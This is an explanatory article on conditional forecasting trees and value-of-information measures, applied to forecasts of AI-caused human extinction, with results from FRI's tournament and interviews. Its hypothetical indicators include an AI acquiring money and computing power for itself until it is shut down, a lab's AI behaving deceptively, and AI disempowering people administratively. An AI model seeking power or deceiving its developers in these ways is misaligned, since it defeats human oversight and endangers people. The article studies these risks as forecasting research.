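# Conditional forecasting trees and intermediate indicators for catastrophe predictions that cannot be scored

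## Why can a forecast of human extinction not be scored?

A conditional forecasting tree links a forecast about a distant outcome to nearer events that people can check. Researchers have tried the method on the question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by 2100. Informed people give very different probabilities, some well below 1 percent and some far above it, and nobody will know who was right until long after governments and companies have had to act. The nearer events, or indicators, can provide some of the evidence early.

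The idea comes from forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to many events and the organisers later score those probabilities against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made these contests well known, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where he and the economist Ezra Karger work, has since used them to study risks to humanity's survival. Tournaments depend on this scoring, but it fails for questions about extinction.

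### How ordinary forecasts get their scores

Take a forecaster who announces a chance of rain every morning. She is well calibrated if rain comes about as often as she says it will:

share of her p-forecasts that came true ≈ p

If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about seventy of every hundred mornings when she says 70 percent. This standard is easy to meet. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

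The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. For a single forecast p it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A 70 percent forecast of rain earns 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Always saying 50 percent earns 0.25 whatever the weather does. (Some authors add a second term for the event not happening, which doubles all these numbers.)

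The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

For the same forecast, the log score is 0.36 after rain and 1.20 after a dry day. The two rules diverge at extreme probabilities. Suppose something happens to which one forecaster gave 1 percent and another 0.01 percent. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and just under 1.00, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite log penalty.

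Statisticians call both rules proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. If she believes q and reports p, she expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Because this holds only on average, scores mean little without many questions, which ordinary tournaments have. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the best method of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project was on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of its daily forecasts, across 200 questions with clear criteria.

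### Where extinction breaks the scoring

Calibration is measured over many forecasts, but humanity can go extinct at most once, so a forecast of extinction is a sample of one. One could pool it with the same person's other 1 percent forecasts, on coups, epidemics or bankruptcies. Good calibration across that pool would be some reassurance, but it would mainly be evidence about the person's forecasts of those other events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* similarly cautions that nobody has evaluated superforecasters, the generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, on forecasts this long-range.

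A forecast of human extinction by 2100 cannot be resolved as "no" until the end of that year. By then, most of today's forecasters will be dead, and governments will long ago have chosen the policies that the forecasts might have informed.

A "yes" could arrive sooner, but nobody would be around to record it. This does more damage than it may seem to, because it makes a proper scoring rule improper. If forecasters collect their scores only in worlds where people survive, the only Brier penalty they ever face is p², and the only log penalty is −ln(1 − p). Both are smallest at p = 0. So a forecaster who privately believes 10 percent, and who cares about her score, should write down zero. The infinite penalty that the log rule threatens her with is one that nobody will ever collect. (FRI's version of the question counts a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, so in principle there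 could be survivors, though hardly a prize committee.)

Even if a referee outside the world could score every forecast and pay out every bet, small probabilities would still be very hard to tell apart. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. If people are still here in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62 percent and the experts 97 percent, so survival favours the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. An observer who initially considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then favour the superforecasters by roughly 50.7 to 49.3.

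Some simple arithmetic shows how much history it would take to do better. Imagine many independent worlds, each going through a comparable century, and suppose that 3 percent is the true rate. Each extinction favours the experts by 3/0.38, or about 7.9. Each survival favours the superforecasters by about 1.027. Weighting the logarithms by how often each result occurs gives the average evidence per world:

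0.03 × ln 7.9 − 0.97 × ln 1.027 ≈ 0.036

We have only one world to observe, but reaching evidence of 20 to 1 would take about 83 on average, since ln 20 is about 3.0 and 3.0/0.036 is about 83. About 8 percent of batches of 83 worlds would contain no extinction at all, and the record would then favor the wrong group. If the superforecasters' figure were true, the number of worlds needed would rise to about 160.

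The forecasts themselves may also be unreliable. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," Karger told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Avital Morris, writing with FRI about what to study after the XPT, says that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to dwell on it. She and FRI regard it as an open question whether good forecasters can tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent.

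The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also surveyed the general public, and asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. The result comes up in the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, where an FRI employee, speaking personally, says the size of the effect was surprising and guesses that experts and superforecasters are less prone to it. That is probably right, but a shift of even one order of magnitude would be larger than the gap between 0.38 and 3 percent.

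### The 2022 tournament

FRI recruited 169 people for the XPT: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons and related subjects (the institute's summary on AI reverses these two numbers). The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously.

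The recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, set out three horizons: under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants were given 59 questions and first forecast alone. They then joined online groups, made up of either superforecasters or experts, where they argued and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and many dropped out. A commenter on FRI's announcement gives dropout rates of 19 percent for the superforecasters and 51 percent for the experts.

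FRI also promised cash prizes for accuracy on the questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, where no such prize was possible, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and offered bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others. The median long-range forecasts were as follows.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
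| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and, in percentage points, furthest apart on AI. FRI had expected argument to bring them together, but Morris writes that participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, also concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

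Anyone who uses these numbers therefore has to choose between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts without a track record to guide the choice. Clancy faced this problem when he asked whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He regards the XPT forecasts as the best available, but he estimates that the experts' answers imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' answers do. In his model, that difference is enough to determine whether speeding up science looks like a good idea, at least for someone who puts a high value on the long-run future.

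### Substitutes for a score

A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out a plan for forecasts of this sort in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They start from a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon (that is, on which the facts allow a clear yes or no) may have little to do with extinction, while questions that plainly concern extinction take decades to resolve. They propose judging the long-range forecasts by substitutes that researchers can measure now or within a few years.

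Forecasts can be scored against other people's judgment instead of the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other team's median forecast. The score arrives in days, whatever the date in the question. The hope is that honest effort becomes the best strategy. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose. That requires ground rules which make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on questions that did have answers, and forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes. Nobody knows whether this carries over to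 2100, and two teams can agree because they share a mistake. The XPT gives some reason for doubt. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks from every source, but this supports the skeptics less than it seems to, because the superforecasters owed their edge to predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

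The other substitute is to score forecasts of a nearer event. Testing forecasts against what happens is more rigorous than testing them against colleagues, provided that the event bears on the distant outcome. Karger and colleagues want indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other, so that each one adds information. A survey after the XPT gives a crude example. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, defined there as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The arrival of such AI would therefore be informative, but 2070 is nearly half a century away, and a useful indicator has to come much sooner.

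The 2022 proposal arranges such events in a conditional tree, which branches at each one. Its sample tree begins with whether AI scores above 70 percent on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. The chance that world economic growth exceeds 15 percent a year by 2045 is 45 percent if it does and 10 percent if it does not (both figures are invented). An existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 appears later in the tree. A deliberately useless tree, included for contrast, begins with whether the Red Sox win the World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15 percent either way. The proposal scores each candidate first question by dividing the gap between the average forecasts on its two branches by the disagreement that remains among forecasters within each branch. A question therefore scores higher when the averages are further apart and the forecasters on each branch agree more closely.

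The event also needs a real chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would drastically raise anyone's forecast of nuclear extinction, but the proposal's illustrative probability for it is below 1 in 100,000, so it makes little sense to plan on learning from it. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people is much more likely, at 1 to 10 percent, but would barely change the forecast. Good indicators lie between these two, and FRI later combined an event's probability and its effect on the forecast in a single measure, the value of information.

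Karger and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to know whether the people who nominate indicators choose well, and that nobody knows how fast the link between near and distant events weakens. The first problem appeared in the XPT, which included many short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 that have since resolved. But the two groups had agreed from the start on many of the short-range questions, while disagreeing strongly about the dangers those questions were supposed to foreshadow. Morris points out that if people who fear extinction by 2100 and people who do not both expect the same events by 2030, the outcomes will not show which of them is right.

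## How does a conditional tree work, and how is an indicator's value measured?

People who expect the same events by 2030 can still disagree about what those events would mean. A conditional forecast, written P(U|c), is the probability that a forecaster gives to the ultimate question U, here extinction from AI by 2100, assuming that the indicator c occurs. A conditional tree joins several such forecasts. Because the rules of probability tie them together, anyone can check a tree for consistency and work out how much each indicator matters to the person who made the tree.

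### Three numbers fix the fourth

An indicator either occurs or does not, so a forecast of U is a weighted average of two conditional forecasts:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction from AI a 1 percent chance. The indicator is that by 2030 some developer has to shut down an expensive AI system because it has been acquiring money and computing power for itself. She gives this a 20 percent chance, and says it would raise her forecast of extinction to 3 percent. She hasn't said what she would think if no such shutdown happened, but she no longer has any choice about it. Futures with a shutdown contribute 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 percentage points to her 1 percent. The other 0.4 points have to come from the 80 percent of futures without one, which makes her forecast there 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 percent. In general,

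P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

A survey therefore needs to ask for only three numbers. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) in *Conditional Trees*, the FRI report that developed the method.

The same identity puts a ceiling on how alarming an indicator can be. The product P(c) × P(U|c) is the part of the extinction risk that includes the indicator, and it can't be larger than the whole risk, so

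P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

For the forecaster above, the ceiling is 1 percent divided by 0.2, or 5 percent. An answer of exactly 5 percent would mean she thinks AI never causes extinction without such a shutdown coming first. If she answered 10 percent, she would have to change at least one of her three numbers. McCaslin and colleagues checked their survey's answers against this rule and prompted respondents to revise any that broke it. Her actual answer of 3 percent is three fifths of the ceiling, so she thinks the shutdown happens in 60 percent of the futures in which AI kills everyone.

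The more likely an event is, the less its occurrence can raise a forecast. An event with a 50 percent chance can at most double the forecast, while one with a 1 percent chance could in principle multiply it by 100.

### A tree with two indicators

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain events in which the links carry probabilities. The links need not be causal. For example, a falling barometer is a good indicator of a storm even though it doesn't cause one.

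Suppose the same forecaster adds a second indicator, which is whether AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it. She gives this a 25 percent chance if there has been a shutdown by 2030, and a 4 percent chance if there hasn't. The tree now has four paths, and she estimates the probability of extinction at the end of each. All the numbers are invented.

| Shutdown by 2030? | Million deaths by 2050? | Chance of this path | Forecast of extinction at its end | Contribution to P(U) |
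|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (20%) | Yes (25%) | 5% | 9% | 0.450 points |
| Yes (20%) | No (75%) | 15% | 1% | 0.150 points |
| No (80%) | Yes (4%) | 3.2% | 6.5% | 0.208 points |
| No (80%) | No (96%) | 76.8% | 0.25% | 0.192 points |

The chance of each path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the last column multiplies that chance by the forecast at the end of the path. These contributions add up to the overall forecast of 1 percent. The forecast for each branch of the first fork is the average of the forecasts at its ends, weighted by their probabilities. This gives 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3 percent after a shutdown and 0.04 × 6.5 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.5 percent without one.

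The effects of two indicators can't be measured separately and then multiplied if the indicators overlap. Taken alone, the shutdown triples her 1 percent forecast, and the million deaths raise it to about 8 percent. Multiplying three by eight would put the forecast at 24 percent if both happen, but the tree has 9. A forecast of 24 percent is impossible for her because she gives both events together only a 5 percent chance. Even if the catastrophe could happen only when both events do, her forecast in that case would be 1 percent divided by 0.05, or 20 percent. The indicators overlap because a shutdown makes the later disaster more likely, so the rise in her forecast after a shutdown already includes some of the rise that the disaster would cause.

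This is why a proper tree takes so much work. A forecaster has to supply three branch probabilities and four final forecasts for two indicators, but fifteen branch probabilities and sixteen final forecasts for four. McCaslin and colleagues asked for forecasts on all sixteen combinations of four indicators, but only from their superforecasters, because they considered the task too laborious for the experts.

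### Expected updates are zero

Rearranging the first identity gives a rule about changes of mind:

P(c) × [P(U|c) − P(U)] + P(not c) × [P(U|not c) − P(U)] = 0

The forecaster has a 20 percent chance of raising the forecast by 2 percentage points and an 80 percent chance of lowering it by half a point. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 0.4 points, so the expected change is zero. This is true for every coherent forecaster and every indicator.

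So a forecaster cannot coherently expect an indicator to raise her forecast on average. If she is sure she will be more worried in five years, she already has a reason to be more worried and should raise her forecast today. Likewise, if seeing a warning sign would raise her forecast, not seeing it should lower her forecast at least slightly. The interviews by McCaslin and colleagues mostly asked for events that would increase people's concern, but each event named also implies a decrease on the branch where it does not happen. Someone who would be alarmed by the event but unmoved by its absence has made a mistake, unless she thinks the event is so unlikely that she learns almost nothing from its absence.

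The rule applies to the average of the possible updated forecasts, not the most likely one. The forecaster above has an 80 percent chance of becoming less worried. If the shutdown doesn't come and she lowers her forecast to 0.5 percent, that isn't evidence that she was too worried before, because her original forecast already allowed for that possibility.

The rule also uses her own probability for the indicator, so someone who thinks a shutdown is much less likely than she does will expect her forecast to fall on average. This matters when comparing two people.

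### How much uncertainty an indicator removes

If the average change is always zero, it can't serve as a measure of how informative an indicator is. FRI uses the value of information (VOI), which counts movement in either direction. One way to define it begins with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50 percent, where a forecaster knows least, and 0 at both 0 and 100 percent. At 1 percent it is 0.0808 bits. VOI is the entropy of today's forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts that the indicator would lead to:

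VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U|c)) − P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))

For the shutdown, the entropy is 0.1944 bits at 3 percent and 0.0454 bits at 0.5 percent. Weighted by 20 and 80 percent, these average 0.0752 bits, so the VOI is about 0.0056 bits.

If the shutdown happens, the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.19 bits, because the bad news makes somebody who was nearly sure of survival less sure. But averaged over both outcomes, learning the answer can never increase uncertainty.

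The other definition measures how far the forecast moves. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a new forecast p′ from an old forecast p is

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

If the forecaster now believes p′, this is how much she expects her logarithmic score to improve if she reports p′ instead of p. It is positive whether her probability rises or falls. It is 0.0190 bits if the shutdown occurs and 0.0022 bits if it does not, and the weighted average is again 0.0056 bits.

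Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) prove in *CruxBench*, which estimates VOI from prediction-market prices, that the average divergence always equals the average drop in entropy. The proof relies on the expected update being zero, which means that the old forecast is the average of the new ones. On a single branch, the two quantities can be quite different. A footnote by McCaslin and colleagues equates them on the branch where the indicator occurs, but there the divergence is 0.019 bits while the entropy rises by 0.114 bits.

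Raw VOI makes people with very different forecasts hard to compare. Someone at 20 percent has 0.72 bits of uncertainty that an indicator might remove, while someone at 0.1 percent has 0.0114 bits, about a sixtieth as much. McCaslin and colleagues give the extreme case of a man whose P(U) is one in a million. By the ceiling rule, he can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that raises his forecast to 0.1 percent. Even the best possible indicator has a tiny VOI for him.

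The remedy is to divide by the most that the person could learn. An oracle who revealed whether U will happen would remove all the uncertainty, so the maximum VOI is H(P(U)), and

POM VOI = VOI / H(P(U))

This percent of maximum is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the indicator to remove. The shutdown scores 0.0056/0.0808, or 6.9 percent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, has two examples that help show what scores of this size mean. They concern existential catastrophe, a slightly wider outcome than extinction. In the first, a skeptic puts the risk at 1 percent and gives the indicator a 20 percent chance of happening. The skeptic's estimate would rise to 3.37 percent if it happened and fall to 0.41 percent if it did not, and the formula gives a score of about 9 percent. In the second, a concerned participant puts the risk at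 25 percent and also gives the indicator a 20 percent chance. Her estimate would instead fall to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it did not, for a score of about 5 percent.

The scores of separate indicators can't simply be added together. In the two-indicator tree, the million deaths score 18.8 percent alone and the shutdown 6.9 percent, which sum to almost 26. But learning both answers would remove only about 20 percent of the forecaster's uncertainty, because the indicators overlap. If she could learn about the deaths first, the shutdown would add only another 1.4 points. This overlap is why weakly correlated indicators are preferable. Two indicators can also score higher together than their separate scores combined, when neither means much without the other.

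VOI is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who believed that the World Series determines humanity's fate could give it a high VOI. The measure identifies what would change a forecaster's mind, but not whether that change would be justified. It also doesn't depend on when an indicator resolves. An indicator that resolves in 2070 can score higher than one that resolves in 2030, even though the later one would be of little use to a government that has to decide in 2031.

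### A rare shock and a common nudge

How does VOI trade an event's probability against its effect? Compare two cases that both start from P(U) = 0.1 percent.

The first case comes from a superforecaster in FRI's study of extinction caused by AI. The indicator was that by 2030 AI systems prevent a substantial number of people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting certain homes or jobs. The superforecaster gave this a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised the forecast of extinction to 10 percent if it happened. The second case is invented. Its indicator has a 30 percent chance of happening and would only double the forecast.

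| | Rare shock | Common nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the indicator | 0.5% | 30% |
| Forecast if it occurs | 10% | 0.2% |
| Forecast if it does not | 0.0503% | 0.0571% |
| Entropy now | 0.01141 bits | 0.01141 bits |
| Expected entropy afterwards | 0.00855 bits | 0.01113 bits |
| VOI | 0.00286 bits | 0.00028 bits |
| Percent of maximum VOI | 25% | 2.4% |

The third row follows from the first identity, which gives (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10)/0.995 for the rare shock and (0.001 − 0.30 × 0.002)/0.70 for the common nudge. The expected entropy is 0.005 × 0.4690 + 0.995 × 0.00623 = 0.00855 for the rare shock and 0.30 × 0.02081 + 0.70 × 0.00698 = 0.01113 for the common nudge.

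The rare shock is worth about ten times as much as the common nudge, although it is only a sixtieth as likely. The respondent is 99.5 percent sure that the shock will not happen, but by these numbers it would come before half of all extinctions from AI and occur in only about 1 in 220 of the futures in which AI does not kill everyone. The common nudge would come before 60 percent of the extinctions but also occur in 30 percent of the other futures, so it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

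However, the 25 percent score depends heavily on the respondent's estimate of the indicator's probability. About 92 percent of the VOI comes from the branch with a 1-in-200 chance. If the respondent had given the indicator a 0.1 percent chance instead of 0.5 percent and kept the other two numbers the same, the score would have been 4.7 percent. Nobody has shown that forecasters can reliably tell 0.1 percent from 0.5 percent for events like this. A score for a common event with moderate effects depends much less on distinguishing such small probabilities.

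Another reasonable measure could also change the ranking, as Dai and colleagues note. They mention one called impact, the absolute change in a belief. The forecast moves by an average of 0.099 percentage points for the rare shock and 0.06 for the common nudge, so both measures rank the rare shock higher, though by different margins. If the common event tripled the forecast instead of doubling it, its average movement would be 0.12 points, which is more than the rare shock's, but its percent of maximum VOI would be only 10. VOI gives more weight to large proportional changes near zero, as the logarithmic score does. That is a choice, but it seems right for extinction, since the difference between 0.1 and 10 percent would matter a great deal to anyone making policy.

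### Relative risk and the likelihood ratio

FRI also reports relative risk, P(U|c)/P(U), which is the factor by which the forecast changes if the indicator occurs. It is 100 for the rare shock and 2 for the common nudge. Relative risk is easy to understand, and the ceiling rule limits it to 1/P(c), but it doesn't account for how likely the indicator is to occur.

The likelihood ratio has the same gap. It compares how often the indicator would occur in futures with and without extinction:

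likelihood ratio = P(c|U) / P(c|not U)

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to weigh evidence that has already arrived, since multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The ratio is 0.5/0.0045, or about 111, for the rare shock and about 2 for the common nudge. It isn't enough to decide which evidence is worth waiting for, because it leaves out how likely the evidence is to appear. If the rare shock were a hundred times rarer, with a 0.005 percent chance, and the forecast if it happens stayed at 10 percent, the likelihood ratio would still be 111 and the relative risk still 100. But the percent of maximum VOI would fall from 25 to 0.23, because the forecaster would almost certainly wait until 2030 and learn next to nothing. Dai and colleagues report that the field adopted VOI because of this defect in likelihood ratios.

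Averaging coherent people's answers can produce a combination that no coherent person could hold. Suppose the rare shock and the common nudge were two people's answers about the same event. Their average relative risk would be 51 and their average probability for the event about 15 percent, but at that probability the relative risk can be at most about 6.6. McCaslin and colleagues compute the percent of maximum VOI for each person before averaging, and warn that average relative updates sometimes tell "quite a different story".

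### When an indicator informs both sides and settles nothing

VOI concerns one person. To see whether an indicator would bring two people together, FRI uses the value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which the indicator's outcome is expected to shrink their disagreement. The calculation needs a measure of disagreement first. McCaslin and colleagues ask how much each forecaster would gain, in Kullback-Leibler terms, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, and count both directions because nobody knows who is right. If a and b are the two forecasts, adding the directions gives

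D = (a − b) × log₂[odds(a) / odds(b)]

where odds(a) is a/(1 − a). (Taking the average of the directions instead would halve every D and leave the percentages below unchanged.) VOD is then

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if c occurs + P(not c) × D if it does not]

The two people may disagree about P(c), so FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds. Dividing VOD by the disagreement gives a percent of maximum, as with VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues call an indicator expected to reduce disagreement a convergent crux, and one expected to increase it a divergent crux.

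The forecaster introduced at the beginning puts the catastrophe at 1 percent, and a more worried colleague puts it at 20 percent. Both give the shutdown a 20 percent chance. The skeptic would move to 3 percent if the shutdown happened and 0.5 percent if it did not, while her colleague would move to 40 percent or 15 percent. The indicator is worth 6.9 percent of the maximum to the skeptic and 5.5 percent to her colleague.

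| | Skeptic | Worried colleague | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 20% | 19 points | 0.880 bits |
| Shutdown by 2030 | 3% | 40% | 37 points | 1.639 bits |
| No shutdown | 0.5% | 15% | 14.5 points | 0.744 bits |

The expected disagreement is 0.2 × 1.639 + 0.8 × 0.744 = 0.923 bits. That is more than the current 0.880 bits, so VOD is −0.044 bits, or about −5 percent of the maximum. In percentage points, the expected gap is 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 14.5 = 19, the same as the current gap.

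The gap is unchanged because the expected update is zero. If two people give an indicator the same probability, each expects both forecasts to stay the same on average, so the average difference between them stays the same too. The only exception is when the two change places on one of the branches, so that the skeptic becomes the more worried one. This arithmetic explains the trouble in the 2022 tournament, where the two groups agreed on many of the short-range questions.

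The same pair might instead consider an indicator whose probability they disagree about. The worried colleague gives it a 50 percent chance, and would move to a forecast of 26 percent if it happened and 14 percent if it did not. The skeptic gives it a 10 percent chance, and would move to 5.5 percent or 0.5 percent. Their odds on the indicator are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean is 1 to 3, so the compromise probability is 25 percent. D is 0.532 bits if the event happens and 0.677 if it does not, for a weighted average of 0.641. VOD is 0.239 bits, or 27 percent of the maximum, and the expected gap between their forecasts shrinks from 19 points to 15.25.

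The worried colleague expects to learn less from this indicator than from the shutdown (2.3 percent of the maximum, compared with 5.5 percent), though the skeptic expects to learn more. The gap between their forecasts narrows because they expect different things to happen, and each thinks the other's forecast will change more. On average, the colleague expects the skeptic's forecast to rise from 1 to 3 percent, while the skeptic expects the colleague's to fall from 20 to 15.2 percent.

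## What did the conditional trees study of AI extinction find?

An indicator's value of information depends on a forecaster's own probabilities, so measuring it requires asking people for theirs. FRI did this between May 2022 and October 2023 to find out whether interviews with experts would yield more informative questions about AI than those already on public forecasting platforms. McCaslin and colleagues, who published the results in August 2024, conclude that the interviews probably do. The evidence is suggestive, but the ranking of particular indicators depends on very few people, and sometimes on one.

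### The interviews

FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, whom it found through its funders and its own contacts. It hoped for a mix of high and low estimates of the risk, but most were high. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10 percent and only one put it below 1 percent, whereas the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament said 3 percent. To make up for this, FRI also interviewed three superforecasters chosen for their lower estimates. McCaslin and colleagues say that a test of the method doesn't need a representative sample. That seems right, but the resulting list still mostly reflects what people worried about AI find alarming.

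Each interview took about an hour. After ten minutes of explanation, the interviewee forecast the chance of extinction from AI, then brainstormed events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that forecast the most. The interviewee picked the best candidate, added some detail and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated these steps for 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger and stronger signs of danger. Those years weren't very useful for people who expected advanced AI very soon, so the interviewers began to let them choose their own. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose event led to one of the most valuable questions.

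On average, an event multiplied the interviewee's forecast by 1.89. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, and say in hindsight that they should have. They also noticed that interviewees preferred dramatic, improbable events to likelier, duller ones, and suspect that their technique encouraged this. So the interviews may have missed some likelier events with moderate effects.

### From a remark to a forecasting question

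A team of writers, some of whom had done the interviews, turned these ideas into questions with criteria for a yes or no answer. They tried to preserve each original idea, but adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions when the answer would otherwise have been too close to certain. The study counts 75 questions, although its appendix marks 15 of them as not completed.

The question that both groups of forecasters later ranked first for 2030 began as an interviewee's worry about a "warning shot", a harmful event that alerts people to a larger danger. The interviewee imagined AI leaving many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative domain, for example by blacklisting them. This would cause significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. The final question, called "administrative disempowerment", resolves yes if AI systems do any one of five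 things in some country by 2030.

| What AI systems do | Minimum scale | FRI's reference figure |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze people's assets | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime |
| Stop citizens of a liberal democracy from voting in a national election | 5% of those of voting age | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of felony convictions |
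| Restrict travel or movement | More than 3% of residents for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
| Restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it | More than 10% of the population for three months | None |
| Legally bar people from certain housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

These criteria are far easier to apply than the interviewee's remark, but they include some events that the interviewee probably didn't have in mind. For instance, a government's automated filter would count if it blocked some legal websites for more than a tenth of the population for three months. The criteria also leave out the inadequate response.

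That omission matters because an alarming event might make people safer. The final wording leaves each respondent to guess how people would respond, whereas the interviewee's version assumed they would respond poorly. Will Aldred, a reader of FRI's announcement of the study, was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after such a warning shot as without one. He wrote that a warning shot suggests AI is dangerous but could also push governments and companies to take the danger seriously, and that it isn't obvious which effect is larger. FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the experts might expect people to react weakly to an administrative lockout or to find it hard to recover from. In a separate FRI project, concerned participants said that warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would lower their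 forecasts.

### One minute per question, then twenty

Careful forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so FRI first shortened the list. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, estimating the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. Five colleagues and collaborators familiar with the concerned experts' views stood in for the experts. FRI kept eleven questions. Most had scored well with the superforecasters, the stand-ins or both, or seemed likely to narrow the gap between the two groups, but FRI picked two at random from the bottom half of the list as a check. It then added two popular AI questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for a total of thirteen.

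The same eight superforecasters answered all thirteen questions in the main survey and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions. In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters rated eight more platform questions and two more from the interviews. FRI had not yet devised the percent of maximum VOI, so none of them was aiming for a high score on it.

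### What would change each group's mind

On average, the superforecasters gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.25 percent, and the experts gave it 16.8 percent. For ten of the questions, the table gives each group's average percent of maximum VOI (POM), its probability for the indicator, P(c), and its relative risk (RR).

| Indicator | Super-forecasters: POM | P(c) | RR | Experts: POM | P(c) | RR |
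|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | 6% | 23 | not asked | | |
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 3.55% | 16% | 13 | 1.26% | 37% | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 54% | 1.4 |
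| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 25% | 0.8 |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively (2030) | 0.98% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 66% | 1.1 |
| High AI spending, alignment looks hard, little political attention (2070) | 0.54% | 38% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 19% | 4.2 |
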